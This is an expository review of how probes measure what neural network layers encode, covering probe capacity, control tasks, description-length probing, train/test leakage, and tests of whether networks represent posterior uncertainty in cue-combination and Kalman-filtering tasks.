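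Yang and colleagues prove that a sufficient representation that also minimises the information bottleneck objective contains no information about domain features, which they define as independent of the features that determine the class. Ordinary training does not minimise this objective directly, and they acknowledge that real networks may compress only partly. Minimality on the training data also does not determine how a layer responds to foreign images. If the training set contains only one kind of image, every representation has zero information about the kind on that set, because the kind never varies. Measuring whether a layer keeps this information therefore requires a mixture of familiar and foreign images.

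For the experiments, Yang and colleagues took ResNet-50 networks with ImageNet weights and trained them further on single-domain datasets. They then tested several methods of detecting foreign images. For each method, they report the share of foreign images that it accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. These are the results for colon tissue, averaged over eight sets of foreign images:

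| Detection method | Foreign images accepted | Tissue of unfamiliar classes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the trained network's output | 53.0% | 59.1% |
| Distance to training images in the trained network's features | 13.2% | 40.0% |
| Distance to training images in DINOv2's features | 0.0% | 67.4% |
| DINOv2 as a filter, then distance in the trained network's features | 0.2% | 41.5% |

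DINOv2 is an image encoder trained on a wide variety of images but not on colon tissue. Its features separated foreign images almost perfectly but were poor at detecting tissue from a class missing from the network's training set. Combining DINOv2 with the trained network worked well on foreign images and kept nearly all of the network's ability to detect unfamiliar tissue.

The output confidence failed on images that no person would confuse with colon tissue. It accepted 38.2% of handwritten digits and 96.1% of photographs of textures. (The paper's abstract gives 53% for the digits, but that is the average over all eight sets.)

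The table also suggests that the network had kept some information about the domain. The first two methods use the same trained network, and switching from its output to its features cut the error from 53.0% to 13.2%. Much of the failure therefore came from how the first method used the network, and only the remaining gap to DINOv2 could reflect information missing from the features. Yang and colleagues say they did not measure this information directly, and that a layer could contain a lot of it while detection remained poor. A probe trained on the features of both networks to separate familiar from foreign images would test this explanation more directly.

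## Choosing the probe: capacity, sample size and controls

Apart from sampling error, every probe score is a lower bound on the information a representation holds about the probe's target. A weak probe therefore makes the representation look less sufficient than it is when the target is the task variable Y, and more minimal than it is when the target is the input X.

### What a weak probe can get wrong

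| Conclusion about T | Evidence for it | Can a weak probe produce it by mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | High score for Y | No, if the ceiling is right |
| Not sufficient | Low score for Y | Yes |
| Minimal | Low score for X or for an unneeded variable | Yes |
| Not minimal | High score for X or for an unneeded variable | No, if the floor is right |

Logistic regression is enough to show that a layer keeps the class information if it gets close to the maximum possible score, but showing that a layer has discarded the rest of the input requires the strongest input probe that the data can support.

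The worst combination is a strong task probe with a weak input probe, because it can make almost any layer look both sufficient and minimal. In the 2-bit example, where the task is to report A, T = (A xor B, B) contains the whole input. A small nonlinear task probe and a linear input probe each recover 1 bit from T, as they would if T were just A, so T looks sufficient and minimal. With nonlinear probes for both targets, T correctly looks sufficient but not minimal. With linear probes for both, T seems to contain no information about A, which is wrong by Shannon's measure but true for linear decoders.

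Using the same class of probe for both targets avoids the false ideal. The output layers have to differ, so in practice this means using the same hidden layers, training examples and amount of tuning. Even then, the probe may be large enough for one target but not the other. A probe with 200 hidden units and a linear output layer is wide enough for ten classes, but its reconstructions of an image can vary in at most 200 directions. A researcher should therefore check for each target whether a larger probe scores higher.

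### How powerful a probe should be

Alain and Bengio chose linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) because the last layer of a classifier is linear. A linear probe on an earlier layer measures how well a linear classifier can already separate the classes there. Training the probe is also a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the probes' error fell almost steadily, from 99% on the raw image to 31% after the last block.

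Even a linear probe can be large. The first layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, have a few million activations each, so a linear probe for 1,000 classes would need billions of weights. Alain and Bengio warn that such a probe may overfit, and suggest using a fixed random subset of the activations or averaging each channel over the image. A linear probe's capacity thus depends on the layer's width, which complicates comparisons between wide and narrow layers.

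Linear probes also miss anything that depends on combinations of activations. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, derive a wider family of simple probes from a symmetry argument:

1. Suppose that two networks give identical output scores for every input. Under mild conditions, their last hidden layers differ only by an invertible matrix and a constant shift.
2. A property should not seem present in one network and absent in the other because of this difference. Any score that a probe in the class can compute from one layer must therefore be available from the other.
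3. To keep probes simple, require every probe in the class to be a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of functions.
4. The only classes that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some chosen degree.

Linear probes are polynomial probes of degree 1. Degree-2 probes add products of pairs of activations, which lets them recover A from t₁ = A xor B and t₂ = B, because A = t₁ + t₂ − 2t₁t₂. On a task that depended on agreement between words, degree-2 probes beat linear ones by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points of AUROC (the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one). The theorem does not rule out small neural networks as probes, though. Their first layer can also absorb any change of coordinates, and they fail only the third requirement, which is one of several definitions of simplicity.

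Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, by contrast, recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex. Each probe's score is a lower bound on I(T;Y), so the highest score is the closest to the true value. They reject the worry that a strong probe might learn the task itself because, in terms of mutual information, learning the task from T is the same as finding the information in T.

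Pimentel and colleagues' (2020) own results show how hard this advice is to follow. They compared BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the sentence, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT's vectors determine the word, so in theory they contain at least as much information about its part of speech (noun, verb and so on) as fastText's do. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss, but the estimates were still higher for fastText in six of eleven languages, by as much as 0.13 bits in Turkish. They attribute these impossible results to limited training data.

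They also acknowledge that a perfect probe would find the same information in BERT's vectors as in the sentences themselves, because BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors. Such a probe would measure a property of language rather than of BERT. Choosing the strongest probe is therefore a useful rule only within the limits set by the data and the computing budget.

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue for a third way to limit a probe, which is to give it the same architecture as the component that uses the representation. They tested this with attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different words. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits about its grammatical tree on average. A probe built like an attention head recovered up to 28.0 bits from BERT, while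 a more restricted probe modelled on earlier work recovered only 23 and so would have underestimated what the network could use. But none of BERT's actual heads produced weights that closely resembled the trees, so the 28.0 bits a head could extract may be more than any of them does.

This principle suits sufficiency, because the layers after T have to decode Y. It gives less guidance on minimality, because no part of a classifier reconstructs the input. Dubois and colleagues still applied it to their arbitrary labels, and found that larger probes tracked the generalisation gap about as well as matching ones, while smaller probes tracked it less well. Making the probe too small seems worse than failing to match the architecture exactly.

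Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates three properties: whether information is present, whether a linear decoder can extract it, and how complex a decoder must be to extract it. Reporting scores for a series of increasingly powerful probes gives evidence on all three.

### Control tasks

A probe can score well by memorising facts about its training examples. If "dog" is nearly always a noun, a probe that recognises the word can look up the answer, even if the network has no general representation of nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how well a probe can do this by giving it labels that only memorisation can predict:

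1. List the distinct words in the dataset.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, with the same tag frequencies as in the real task.
3. Give every occurrence of a word its random tag, in both the training and test sets.
4. Train a new probe with the same architecture and settings on these tags.
5. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Suppose there are two equally common tags, and 900 of 1,000 test words occur in the training set. A perfect memoriser gets those 900 right and guesses the other 100, getting half of them right, for a control accuracy of 95%. A probe that scores 97% on the real tags and 94% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 3 points, so it could have got most of its score by memorising words. A probe that scores 96% and 70% has a selectivity of 26 points and is better evidence about the representation, despite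 its lower accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang found a contrast of this kind in ELMo, an early language model, with 45 part-of-speech tags:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

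Dropout, which was then the usual way to constrain a probe, did not help. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units made memorisation much harder and barely reduced accuracy. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for this task.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind selectivity that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Its prompting method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The representation also affects control accuracy, because a probe has to identify a word before it can look up its random tag. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to decode from the second layer. If so, control accuracy partly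 measures minimality, since a network that only has to name the part of speech does not need to keep the exact word.

Control tasks of this type need items that recur, such as words. A probe trained on random labels for individual photographs scores at chance on new photographs, whatever its capacity, because it cannot have memorised their labels. Sevetlidis's shuffled species labels therefore check the testing procedure but do not measure how much the probe can memorise. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) removes the need for a control task by testing the probe only on words absent from its training set.

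Recent studies design their controls to rule out specific shortcuts. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), nonlinear probes seemed to decode the colour of objects from six language models. One probe included the right answer among its ten best guesses 82.4% of the time, but the control probe did so 88.2% of the time. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could succeed by listing the common ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state would lead a language model to the right answer. States from early in the model's reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognising a state's position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one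 model and 0.263 in another.

### Description length and sample size

Accuracy and log loss describe a probe at the end of its training. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also count how much effort the probe needed to get there. They imagine a sender who knows T and Y for every example and a receiver who knows only T. The score is the number of bits that the sender needs to transmit all the values of Y. Their online code works in blocks:

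1. Send the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per example for K classes.
2. Train a probe on everything sent so far. The receiver can train an identical one, so the sender never has to transmit its weights.
3. Use the probe's predictions to encode the next block, which costs its log loss in bits.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label, and add up the bits.

Suppose a probe is trained on each of two layers, using 1,000 labels from two equally common classes. It reaches the same final loss on both layers but learns faster on one of them.

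| Examples in block | Examples used for training | Bits per example, easy layer | Bits per example, hard layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 201–500 | 200 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total for 1,000 labels** | | **340 bits** | **500 bits** |

A standard probe would give both layers 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits of usable information. Their description lengths differ because the probe needs more examples to learn the rule from the hard layer. If the final probe's loss averages 0.2 bits per example over all 1,000 examples, encoding the labels with it takes 200 bits. The remaining 140 or 300 bits come from learning the rule, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this excess as the area between the learning curve and its final loss. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that such an excess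 can upper-bound the description length of the trained model's parameters.

Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. Each weight is represented by a probability distribution, and the code length is the expected log loss plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the weights' distribution after training from their distribution before training. Weights that need little precision take few bits to encode. The two codes gave similar results.

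For ELMo's lowest layer, which gives each word a fixed vector, a standard probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). This is possible because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag can depend on the sentence. The online code ranked the real tags ahead, with a description length of 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the random tags. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten probe settings, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

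Description length does not remove the asymmetry between sufficiency and minimality. The reduction in code length below H(Y) still cannot exceed the mutual information on average, so a layer that holds an unneeded variable in a form that is slow to learn will look more minimal than it is. The result also depends on dataset size, because learning the rule adds fewer bits per example as the dataset grows. Comparisons between layers are therefore fair only when each is tested on the same number of examples.

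With too little data for its capacity, a probe may often predict the right class but be far too confident when it is wrong. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probed five versions of a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. Accuracy was more than 25 percentage points above the control in all five. In three, however, the log loss was higher than H(Y), so it gave a lower bound of zero on the information, even though the accuracy clearly showed that information was present.

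### Checking whether a larger probe changes the result

In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov and colleagues tested how much their R² values depended on the decoder. They started with the exact linear solution and added a hidden layer with 1, 4 or 16 times as many units as the layer had filters. They applied these decoders to four layers from each of five networks, with trained weights, random weights and weights trained for reconstruction, which makes 60 cases. They set two standards in advance:

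| Check | Standard for each case | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | R² changes by less than 0.01 between the 4× and 16× decoders | At least 80% of cases | 63% |
| Shuffled targets | A decoder trained on mismatched pairs has a held-out R² below 0.1 | At least 90% of cases | 58% |

Both checks failed. Only 44% of cases passed the saturation check when the layer's inputs varied in at least as many directions as the layer had filters, compared with all 21 of the other cases. For layers in the first group, R² is a lower bound that larger decoders would keep raising, so a low value is weak evidence of compression.

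The shuffled-target failure is harder to interpret. A decoder can memorise mismatched training pairs, but that doesn't help it predict new ones. If the baseline for R² is each entry's own mean, the held-out score should be about zero or negative. A clearly positive score suggests a cause other than memorisation, such as using a single mean for all entries as the baseline, which would reward a decoder for learning that some entries are usually larger than others.

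The comparison between trained and random weights was more stable. In 18 of 20 layers, the difference in R² had the same sign with the linear decoder as with the largest one. The difference changed by a median of 0.010 and at most 0.061. That maximum is larger than the average effect of training in 12 of the 13 models in the main study, so the sign of the difference is more reliable than its size.

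Comparisons can be sounder than absolute values because errors that affect both scores cancel:

measured difference = true difference − (error in first score − error in second score).

Suppose two layers contain 0.9 and 0.7 bits about Y, and a probe misses 0.3 bits in the first and 0.25 in the second. The probe's scores are then 0.6 and 0.45 bits. Both are about a third too low, but their order is right and their difference is 0.15 instead of 0.2. If the probe instead misses 0.5 bits in the first layer and 0.1 in the second, the scores are 0.4 and 0.6, and the order is wrong.

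Errors are most likely to cancel when the two layers have the same size and inputs and store information in similar ways. Trained and random layers meet only part of this condition, which explains why the linear decoder ranked almost a third of such pairs wrongly in the tests with exactly calculated information. Repeating a comparison with a stronger probe is a partial check. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes raised accuracy across its models without changing its conclusions. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a nonlinear probe did no better where a linear one had done badly (in one layer, the nonlinear probe scored 0.525 and the linear one 0.560), which makes it less likely that the linear form caused the poor results.

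### Leakage between training and test sets

Leakage occurs when related examples end up in both the training and test sets. It is more dangerous than a weak probe because it can push a score above the true value. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) used probes to detect language models' false answers to questions about scientists. One nonlinear probe had an AUROC of 0.730 when all questions about a person stayed in the same set and 0.904 when they did not.

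An average can hide leakage in individual categories. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probed the word vectors of a small language model for 35 categories. Keeping variants of the same word on the same side of the train/test split lowered the median accuracy only from 0.874 to 0.841, but one category fell to 0.500, which is chance, so all of its above-chance accuracy had come from leakage.

Leakage can also push accuracy below chance. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) trained a probe to distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply from the same pair was in the training set with the opposite label. The probe tended to repeat that label, and its accuracy was 21.75%. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) found the same pattern. Accuracy was 24.4%, and it rose to 56% when both members of a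 pair were kept in the same set.

To test for this kind of leakage, one can give each group (each person, word or pair) a single random label and keep the suspect train/test split. If the probe then beats chance on the test set, it is using group identity. Shuffling labels one example at a time does not detect the leakage, because it stops related examples from reliably sharing a label.

| Failure | Effect on the score | How it shows | Control that detects it |
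|---|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | Too low | Training and test losses are both high | Larger probes, until the score stops rising |
| Overfitting | Usually too low | Test loss is far above training loss, and may exceed H(Y) even when accuracy beats chance | Training and test losses at several sample sizes |
| Leakage between splits | Usually too high, sometimes below chance | The score changes sharply when related examples stay together | Splits by group, and one random label per group |
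| Probe learning the task itself | High, whatever the network has learned | The probe does as well on random tags, on the raw input or on an untrained network | Control tasks, description length, and the same probe on the input |
| Poor optimisation | Too low | Scores differ between random starts, or a nonlinear probe has a higher training loss than a linear one | Several random starts, and training that begins from the exact linear solution |

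## Comparing a network with reference networks on both measures

A probe loss is hard to interpret without reference values. In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel train a task probe and an input probe on the same hidden layer, then compare both losses with those of networks that are sufficient or minimal by construction. They call this method the functional information bottleneck. It addresses the neuroscience question of whether a network that learns to make accurate estimates from noisy signals also learns to represent how uncertain those estimates are.

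### Why decoding the posterior is not enough

Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, had concluded that it does. In one of their tasks, cue combination, a network estimates a quantity Y, such as an object's location, from two noisy cues, such as sight and sound. Each cue reaches the network as the spike counts of 50 simulated neurons. Each neuron's count varies randomly around an average, which is highest at the neuron's preferred value of Y. A gain that changes from trial to trial multiplies all 50 averages, and a higher gain makes the cue more reliable.

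Orhan and Ma trained the network with squared error, which, as Sevetlidis shows, requires a representation to keep only the mean of the posterior. To find out whether the hidden layer also kept the posterior's width, they froze the layer and grafted it onto a larger network that received a third cue. The best way to combine independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. Suppose that the first two cues together point to 10, and that the third points to 13 with a variance of 2. If the first estimate has a variance of 1, the best combined estimate is

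(10/1 + 13/2) / (1/1 + 1/2) = 11.

If its variance is 4, the answer is 12. The larger network therefore needs the width of the first posterior, which it can get only through the frozen layer. The larger network performed close to the optimum, so Orhan and Ma concluded that the layer had largely preserved the width.

Kalburge and Lengyel object that a layer could pass the same test by merely copying the 100 spike counts, because the layers trained on top of it could calculate the mean and the width. A powerful posterior probe could do the same, so its success does not show that the network has calculated anything. The readout fallacy is crediting a representation with a calculation that the decoder performs.

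*Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues, 2024) uses the retina to illustrate the problem. The retina's activity contains all the information that the brain uses to recognise what is in an image. A decoder as complex as the visual system could therefore name the object from that activity, although the retina does not explicitly encode categories.

Orhan and Ma expected such information to be decodable even from networks that do not need it, because a few random projections of an input can preserve much of its information. By that reasoning, successful decoding is weak evidence about what a network has learned.

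### Tasks with known posteriors

The functional information bottleneck therefore has two requirements. A probe must be able to recover the posterior from the layer, and another probe must fail to recover the rest of the input. Kalburge and Lengyel applied it to three of Orhan and Ma's tasks, for which they could calculate the correct posterior:

- **Cue combination:** estimate one quantity from two cues.
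- **Coordinate transformation:** add an object's location relative to the eye to the position of the eye, which gives the object's location relative to the head.
- **Kalman filtering:** track a moving quantity through a sequence of noisy measurements. The Kalman filter is the standard algorithm for this.

Approximate formulas from Orhan and Ma show how little a minimal layer would need for cue combination. Suppose that neuron i prefers the value φᵢ and fires xᵢ spikes, and that τ is the width of each neuron's bell-shaped response curve. The posterior is then roughly normal, with

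mean = Σ φᵢxᵢ / Σ xᵢ and variance = τ² / Σ xᵢ,

where the sums run over all 100 neurons. The two sums Σ φᵢxᵢ and Σ xᵢ determine the whole posterior. It makes no difference which cue the spikes came from. Sixty spikes from sight and 20 from sound give the same posterior as 40 from each, provided that Σ φᵢxᵢ is the same. If a probe can distinguish these cases, the layer contains more than the posterior.

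In Kalman filtering with a known noise level, the posterior's width depends only on how many measurements have arrived, so a probe could predict it from the time step. To make the task a useful test, Kalburge and Lengyel varied the noise level between sequences without giving it to the network, so that the correct width depends on the measurements themselves.

The networks for the first two tasks had one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units and a linear output. The recurrent network for the third task had 13 hidden units. Kalburge and Lengyel trained all of them with squared error, under three conditions. In the first, training and testing covered all five gain levels from 0.25 to 1.25. In the interpolation condition, training used only the lowest and highest levels. In the extrapolation condition, it used only 0.25 and 0.5, so testing involved more reliable cues than the network had received in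 training. The Kalman task used the same scheme for its noise levels.

The posterior probe had 512 hidden units for the first two tasks and an additional layer for the third. It assigned a probability to each of 210 narrow intervals of Y in cue combination, 209 in coordinate transformation and 300 in Kalman filtering. Predicting intervals forces the probe to match the whole shape of the posterior rather than just its mean and variance. The probe's loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the prediction from the true posterior.

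### The four references

Kalburge and Lengyel plot the posterior probe's loss on the vertical axis and the input probe's loss on the horizontal axis. They show two reference networks as points and two simpler codes as horizontal lines.

| Reference | What it contains | Posterior loss | Input loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying network | The input itself | Low | Low |
| Ideal code | The posterior and nothing else | Low | High |
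| Fixed-width code | The posterior mean, with the same variance assumed on every trial | Intermediate | Not plotted |
| Prior | Nothing about the current input | High | Not plotted |

In the first two tasks, the copying network passes each spike count unchanged to its own hidden unit, and only its output weights are trained. To build the ideal code, Kalburge and Lengyel calculated the logarithm of the true posterior and solved for activations that a fixed matrix maps to that logarithm. The result is what neuroscientists call a probabilistic population code, with as many units as the trained layer.

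A recurrent network with 13 units cannot store a long sequence, so its copying reference stores only the latest 13 measurements. Kalburge and Lengyel chose this number because a Kalman filter limited to 13 measurements almost exactly matched one that used them all. But they made that comparison with the noise level known. When it is unknown, older measurements still help to estimate it, so the copying reference is not fully sufficient.

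### Reading the two losses together

| Posterior probe | Input probe | Likely interpretation | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Poor | The layer holds the posterior and little else | The rest of the input is present in a form that the input probe cannot decode |
| Good | Good | The layer has copied or rearranged its input | The layer encodes the posterior explicitly and keeps the input as well |
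| Poor | Poor | The layer has lost information that the posterior requires | Both probes are too weak |
| Poor | Good | The layer keeps parts of the input that do not determine the posterior | The posterior probe is too weak to calculate the posterior from the input |

If the probes were perfect and the input probe recovered the whole input, the last combination would be impossible. The posterior is a function of the input, so a decoder that reconstructs the input exactly could also calculate the posterior. In practice, an input probe can reconstruct most of the input and still miss the part that determines the width.

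### Results for the feedforward networks

In cue combination and coordinate transformation, the posterior probe did well, but the input probe reconstructed the spike counts about as well as it did from the copying network, so the layers were not minimal. A weak input probe could not have produced this result. *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025), an earlier conference version of the work, used an input probe with two hidden layers of 300 units and reached the same conclusion.

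These findings do not contradict Orhan and Ma's measurements. Both groups found that the hidden layer retains information about the width, but they disagree about whether this is enough to call the layer a representation of the posterior.

The clearest exception was cue combination in the extrapolation condition. Early in training, the posterior was easy to decode. The layer then gradually lost information about its input, and its posterior loss rose to about the level of the fixed-width code. By the end, the layer seemed to encode the best estimate but not how reliable that estimate was. This was hard to detect from the network's answers, which were only mildly worse in the extrapolation condition and still resembled those of an optimal observer.

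Under Sevetlidis's definition, a representation that is minimal for squared error contains only the posterior mean, which is all that the fixed-width code contains. The network may therefore have been moving towards minimality for its training loss while becoming less sufficient for the posterior that the probe was trained to recover.

The conference version also varied the size of the starting weights. Small starting weights usually lead a network to reorganise its representation more during training. When started with small weights, the coordinate-transformation networks compressed their input somewhat at first, then lost that compression as the posterior became easier to decode. None of the networks fitted the task first and compressed later, the sequence that some information-plane studies had reported.

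### Narrow layers

A layer of 200 units can easily hold 100 spike counts, and squared error does not penalise keeping them. Kalburge and Lengyel therefore repeated the cue-combination experiment with 100, 50, 25, 12 and 6 hidden units. They reasoned that a network able to form posterior codes should perform well with as few as four units, because they counted four sufficient statistics. Instead, as the layer shrank, performance fell considerably and the layer lost information about uncertainty.

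This is weaker evidence than it seems. By the formulas above, the posterior in cue combination depends approximately on two sums, and four would be needed only if the layer had to keep separate totals for each cue. More importantly, the posterior mean is the ratio of those two sums, while the network's output is a weighted sum of its hidden units, and no weighted sum of two numbers equals their ratio. The network therefore has to approximate the ratio with many ReLU units, even if those units respond only to the two sums. A six-unit layer could do badly at the task whether or not it encoded the posterior.

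The formulas also show that the 200-unit network could have been nearly minimal. If a hidden unit's weight from neuron i is aφᵢ + b, its total input is a Σ φᵢxᵢ + b Σ xᵢ plus a constant, so it depends on the spike counts only through the two sums. A layer of 200 such units with different values of a, b and the constant could approximate the ratio closely and discard everything else about the spike counts. Training with squared error did not produce that solution.

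### Results for the recurrent networks

The recurrent networks compressed their input, especially measurements from further back in the sequence, but much less than the ideal code did. Kalburge and Lengyel warn that the trained network and the ideal code differ substantially at a lag of seven steps, where the plot's logarithmic scale makes them look similar.

The posterior was considerably harder to decode from these networks than from either reference. During training, the posterior became harder to decode and the input became easier to decode, so both measures moved in the wrong direction. The networks still tracked the moving quantity accurately. Reducing the hidden layer to five units, too few to store the measurements needed for the posterior, did not produce a compact code of the posterior either.

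This result is closest to the table's combination of a poor posterior probe and a good input probe. The layer may have kept recent measurements but not the longer record of their scatter needed to estimate the noise level. But a weak probe could also explain the low posterior score, so the evidence that these networks lack the posterior is less secure than the evidence that the feedforward networks keep their input.

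### Destroying information or keeping it out of a readout

A layer can hold the entire input and still make the posterior available separately, so Kalburge and Lengyel distinguish a strong form of probabilistic representation from a weak one. In the strong form, the layer as a whole has discarded everything except the posterior. In the weak form, the layer may keep unneeded information, but a linear readout can extract the posterior without it. The next layer begins by taking weighted sums, so it could use the posterior and ignore the rest.

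To test for the weak form, they trained a linear posterior probe and compared its loss with the nonlinear probe's. If the linear probe did equally well, the posterior would be available in a simple form.

In cue combination, the linear probe did well throughout training, but it also did well on the copying network. Σ φᵢxᵢ and Σ xᵢ are weighted sums of the spike counts, so a linear readout of the raw input can obtain the posterior. Passing the test therefore does not show anything about what the network has learned.

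Coordinate transformation is a better test. If the two populations fire N₁ and N₂ spikes, the variance of the sum is approximately τ²/N₁ + τ²/N₂, and its inverse is

N₁N₂ / (τ²(N₁ + N₂)).

This contains a product and a ratio, which a linear probe cannot calculate from the spike counts. The probe did better on the trained layer than on the copying network, though worse than on the ideal code. But the gap between the linear and nonlinear probes did not differ significantly from the gap in untrained networks. Passing the spike counts through randomly weighted ReLU units may have been enough to produce most of the improvement.

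In Kalman filtering, the networks showed little sign of making the posterior linearly decodable. The conference version probed only the posterior variance, using linear and nonlinear probes. Networks with large starting weights made the variance somewhat easier to decode linearly, but those with small starting weights did not consistently improve on copying.

### An error in the fixed-width reference

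The fixed-width line depends on which variance the code assumes. Suppose that the true posterior on trial i is normal with variance σᵢ², and that the code has the right mean but always assumes variance v. The posterior probe's loss is KL(true ‖ predicted), which for that trial is

½ [σᵢ²/v − 1 + ln(v/σᵢ²)].

Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives v = the arithmetic mean of the σᵢ². The appendix of Kalburge and Lengyel's paper instead minimises

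½ [v/σᵢ² − 1 + ln(σᵢ²/v)],

which is KL(predicted ‖ true). The best v is then the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of 1/σᵢ².

For two equally common variances, 1 and 4, the arithmetic mean is 2.5, which gives a probe loss of 0.112 nats, and the harmonic mean is 1.6, which gives 0.170 nats. If Kalburge and Lengyel scored the harmonic-mean code with the same loss as the probe, their line would be about 50% too high in this example.

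The error would probably be smaller in their experiments. In cue combination, the posterior variance is roughly proportional to 1/(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are the gains of the two cues. With all 25 pairs of gains equally common, and ignoring random variation in the spike counts, the line would be at 0.046 nats instead of 0.040.

If the line is too high, a network could seem to encode the width when it does no better than the best fixed-width code. Correcting the line could therefore only weaken the case that these networks represent uncertainty, and Kalburge and Lengyel's conclusion is already negative. Their finding that the feedforward layers are not minimal depends on the copying and ideal references, which this error does not affect. The comparison between the extrapolating network and a fixed-width code becomes less exact, because a network on the uncorrected line would be slightly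 worse than the best fixed-width code.

In this example, knowing the width on every trial lowers the loss by only about 0.04 nats compared with the best fixed width. A posterior probe whose own error is that large could not distinguish a layer that encodes uncertainty from one that encodes only the mean.

### How far the method extends

The ideal code and the posterior probe both require the true posterior, so the method is mainly limited to simulated tasks. Kalburge and Lengyel suggest extending it to artificial images drawn from a known statistical model. The method is even harder to apply to brain recordings, because the relevant input and posterior are rarely known for certain.

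Their networks were also small, and all were trained with squared error. The results do not show what would happen in networks trained to output probabilities. Keeping the width would help those networks perform their task, as keeping L helped Sevetlidis's networks. Kalburge and Lengyel list the loss, network width and depth, dropout and added noise as factors that might encourage probabilistic representations.

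They used powerful probes of a fixed size and left the effect of probe capacity for later work. They point out that if only a very large probe could reconstruct the input, simpler circuits reading the same layer might not be able to use the extra information.

### Whether a representation of uncertainty has to be minimal

Minimality is a strict version of invariance, a requirement that neuroscientists already use. In *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022) assess claims about the brain by four criteria: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. Invariance means that the representation of uncertainty stays the same when the source of the uncertainty changes, for example from darkness to fog. They treat the criteria as matters of degree. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) uses the same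 four criteria to classify findings and does not rank any combination as stronger evidence than another. On this view, a layer that fails the minimality test could still represent uncertainty to some extent.

Lippl and colleagues also require invariance to the source of uncertainty, but they accept that one group of neurons could plausibly represent both the uncertainty and its sources. They suggest training a decoder on one source and testing it on another. In cue combination, this could mean training a width probe on trials where only the first cue's gain varies, then testing it on trials where only the second cue's does. A probe on copied spike counts could succeed in training by using only the first cue's neurons and would then fail the test, whereas a probe on a code of the posterior's width would transfer.

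Orhan and Ma's networks show how a hidden layer can encode uncertainty in an orderly way and still retain its input. In a coordinate-transformation network, higher input activity, which means more reliable cues, made the hidden layer's activity sparser, so that fewer units responded, but more strongly. The correlation between input activity and sparsity was 0.81, while average hidden activity did not change significantly with the input. Such a layer fails the minimality test if the spike counts can also be reconstructed from it.

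Minimality also depends on which posterior the researcher chooses. *Representations of uncertainty* (Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel, 2021) describes "fully Bayesian" systems, which represent uncertainty about many variables at once, including some that the current task does not need. If the task is to locate a bicycle, such a system would also represent uncertainty about the bicycle's colour and shape. Koblinger and colleagues argue that this makes it easier to take on new tasks. In coordinate transformation, such a layer might hold separate posteriors for the object's location relative to the eye and for the eye's position. It would fail the minimality test for the sum of these two variables, although it represents uncertainty about more variables than the ideal code does. Adding a reference network that encodes both posteriors would distinguish this case from copying.

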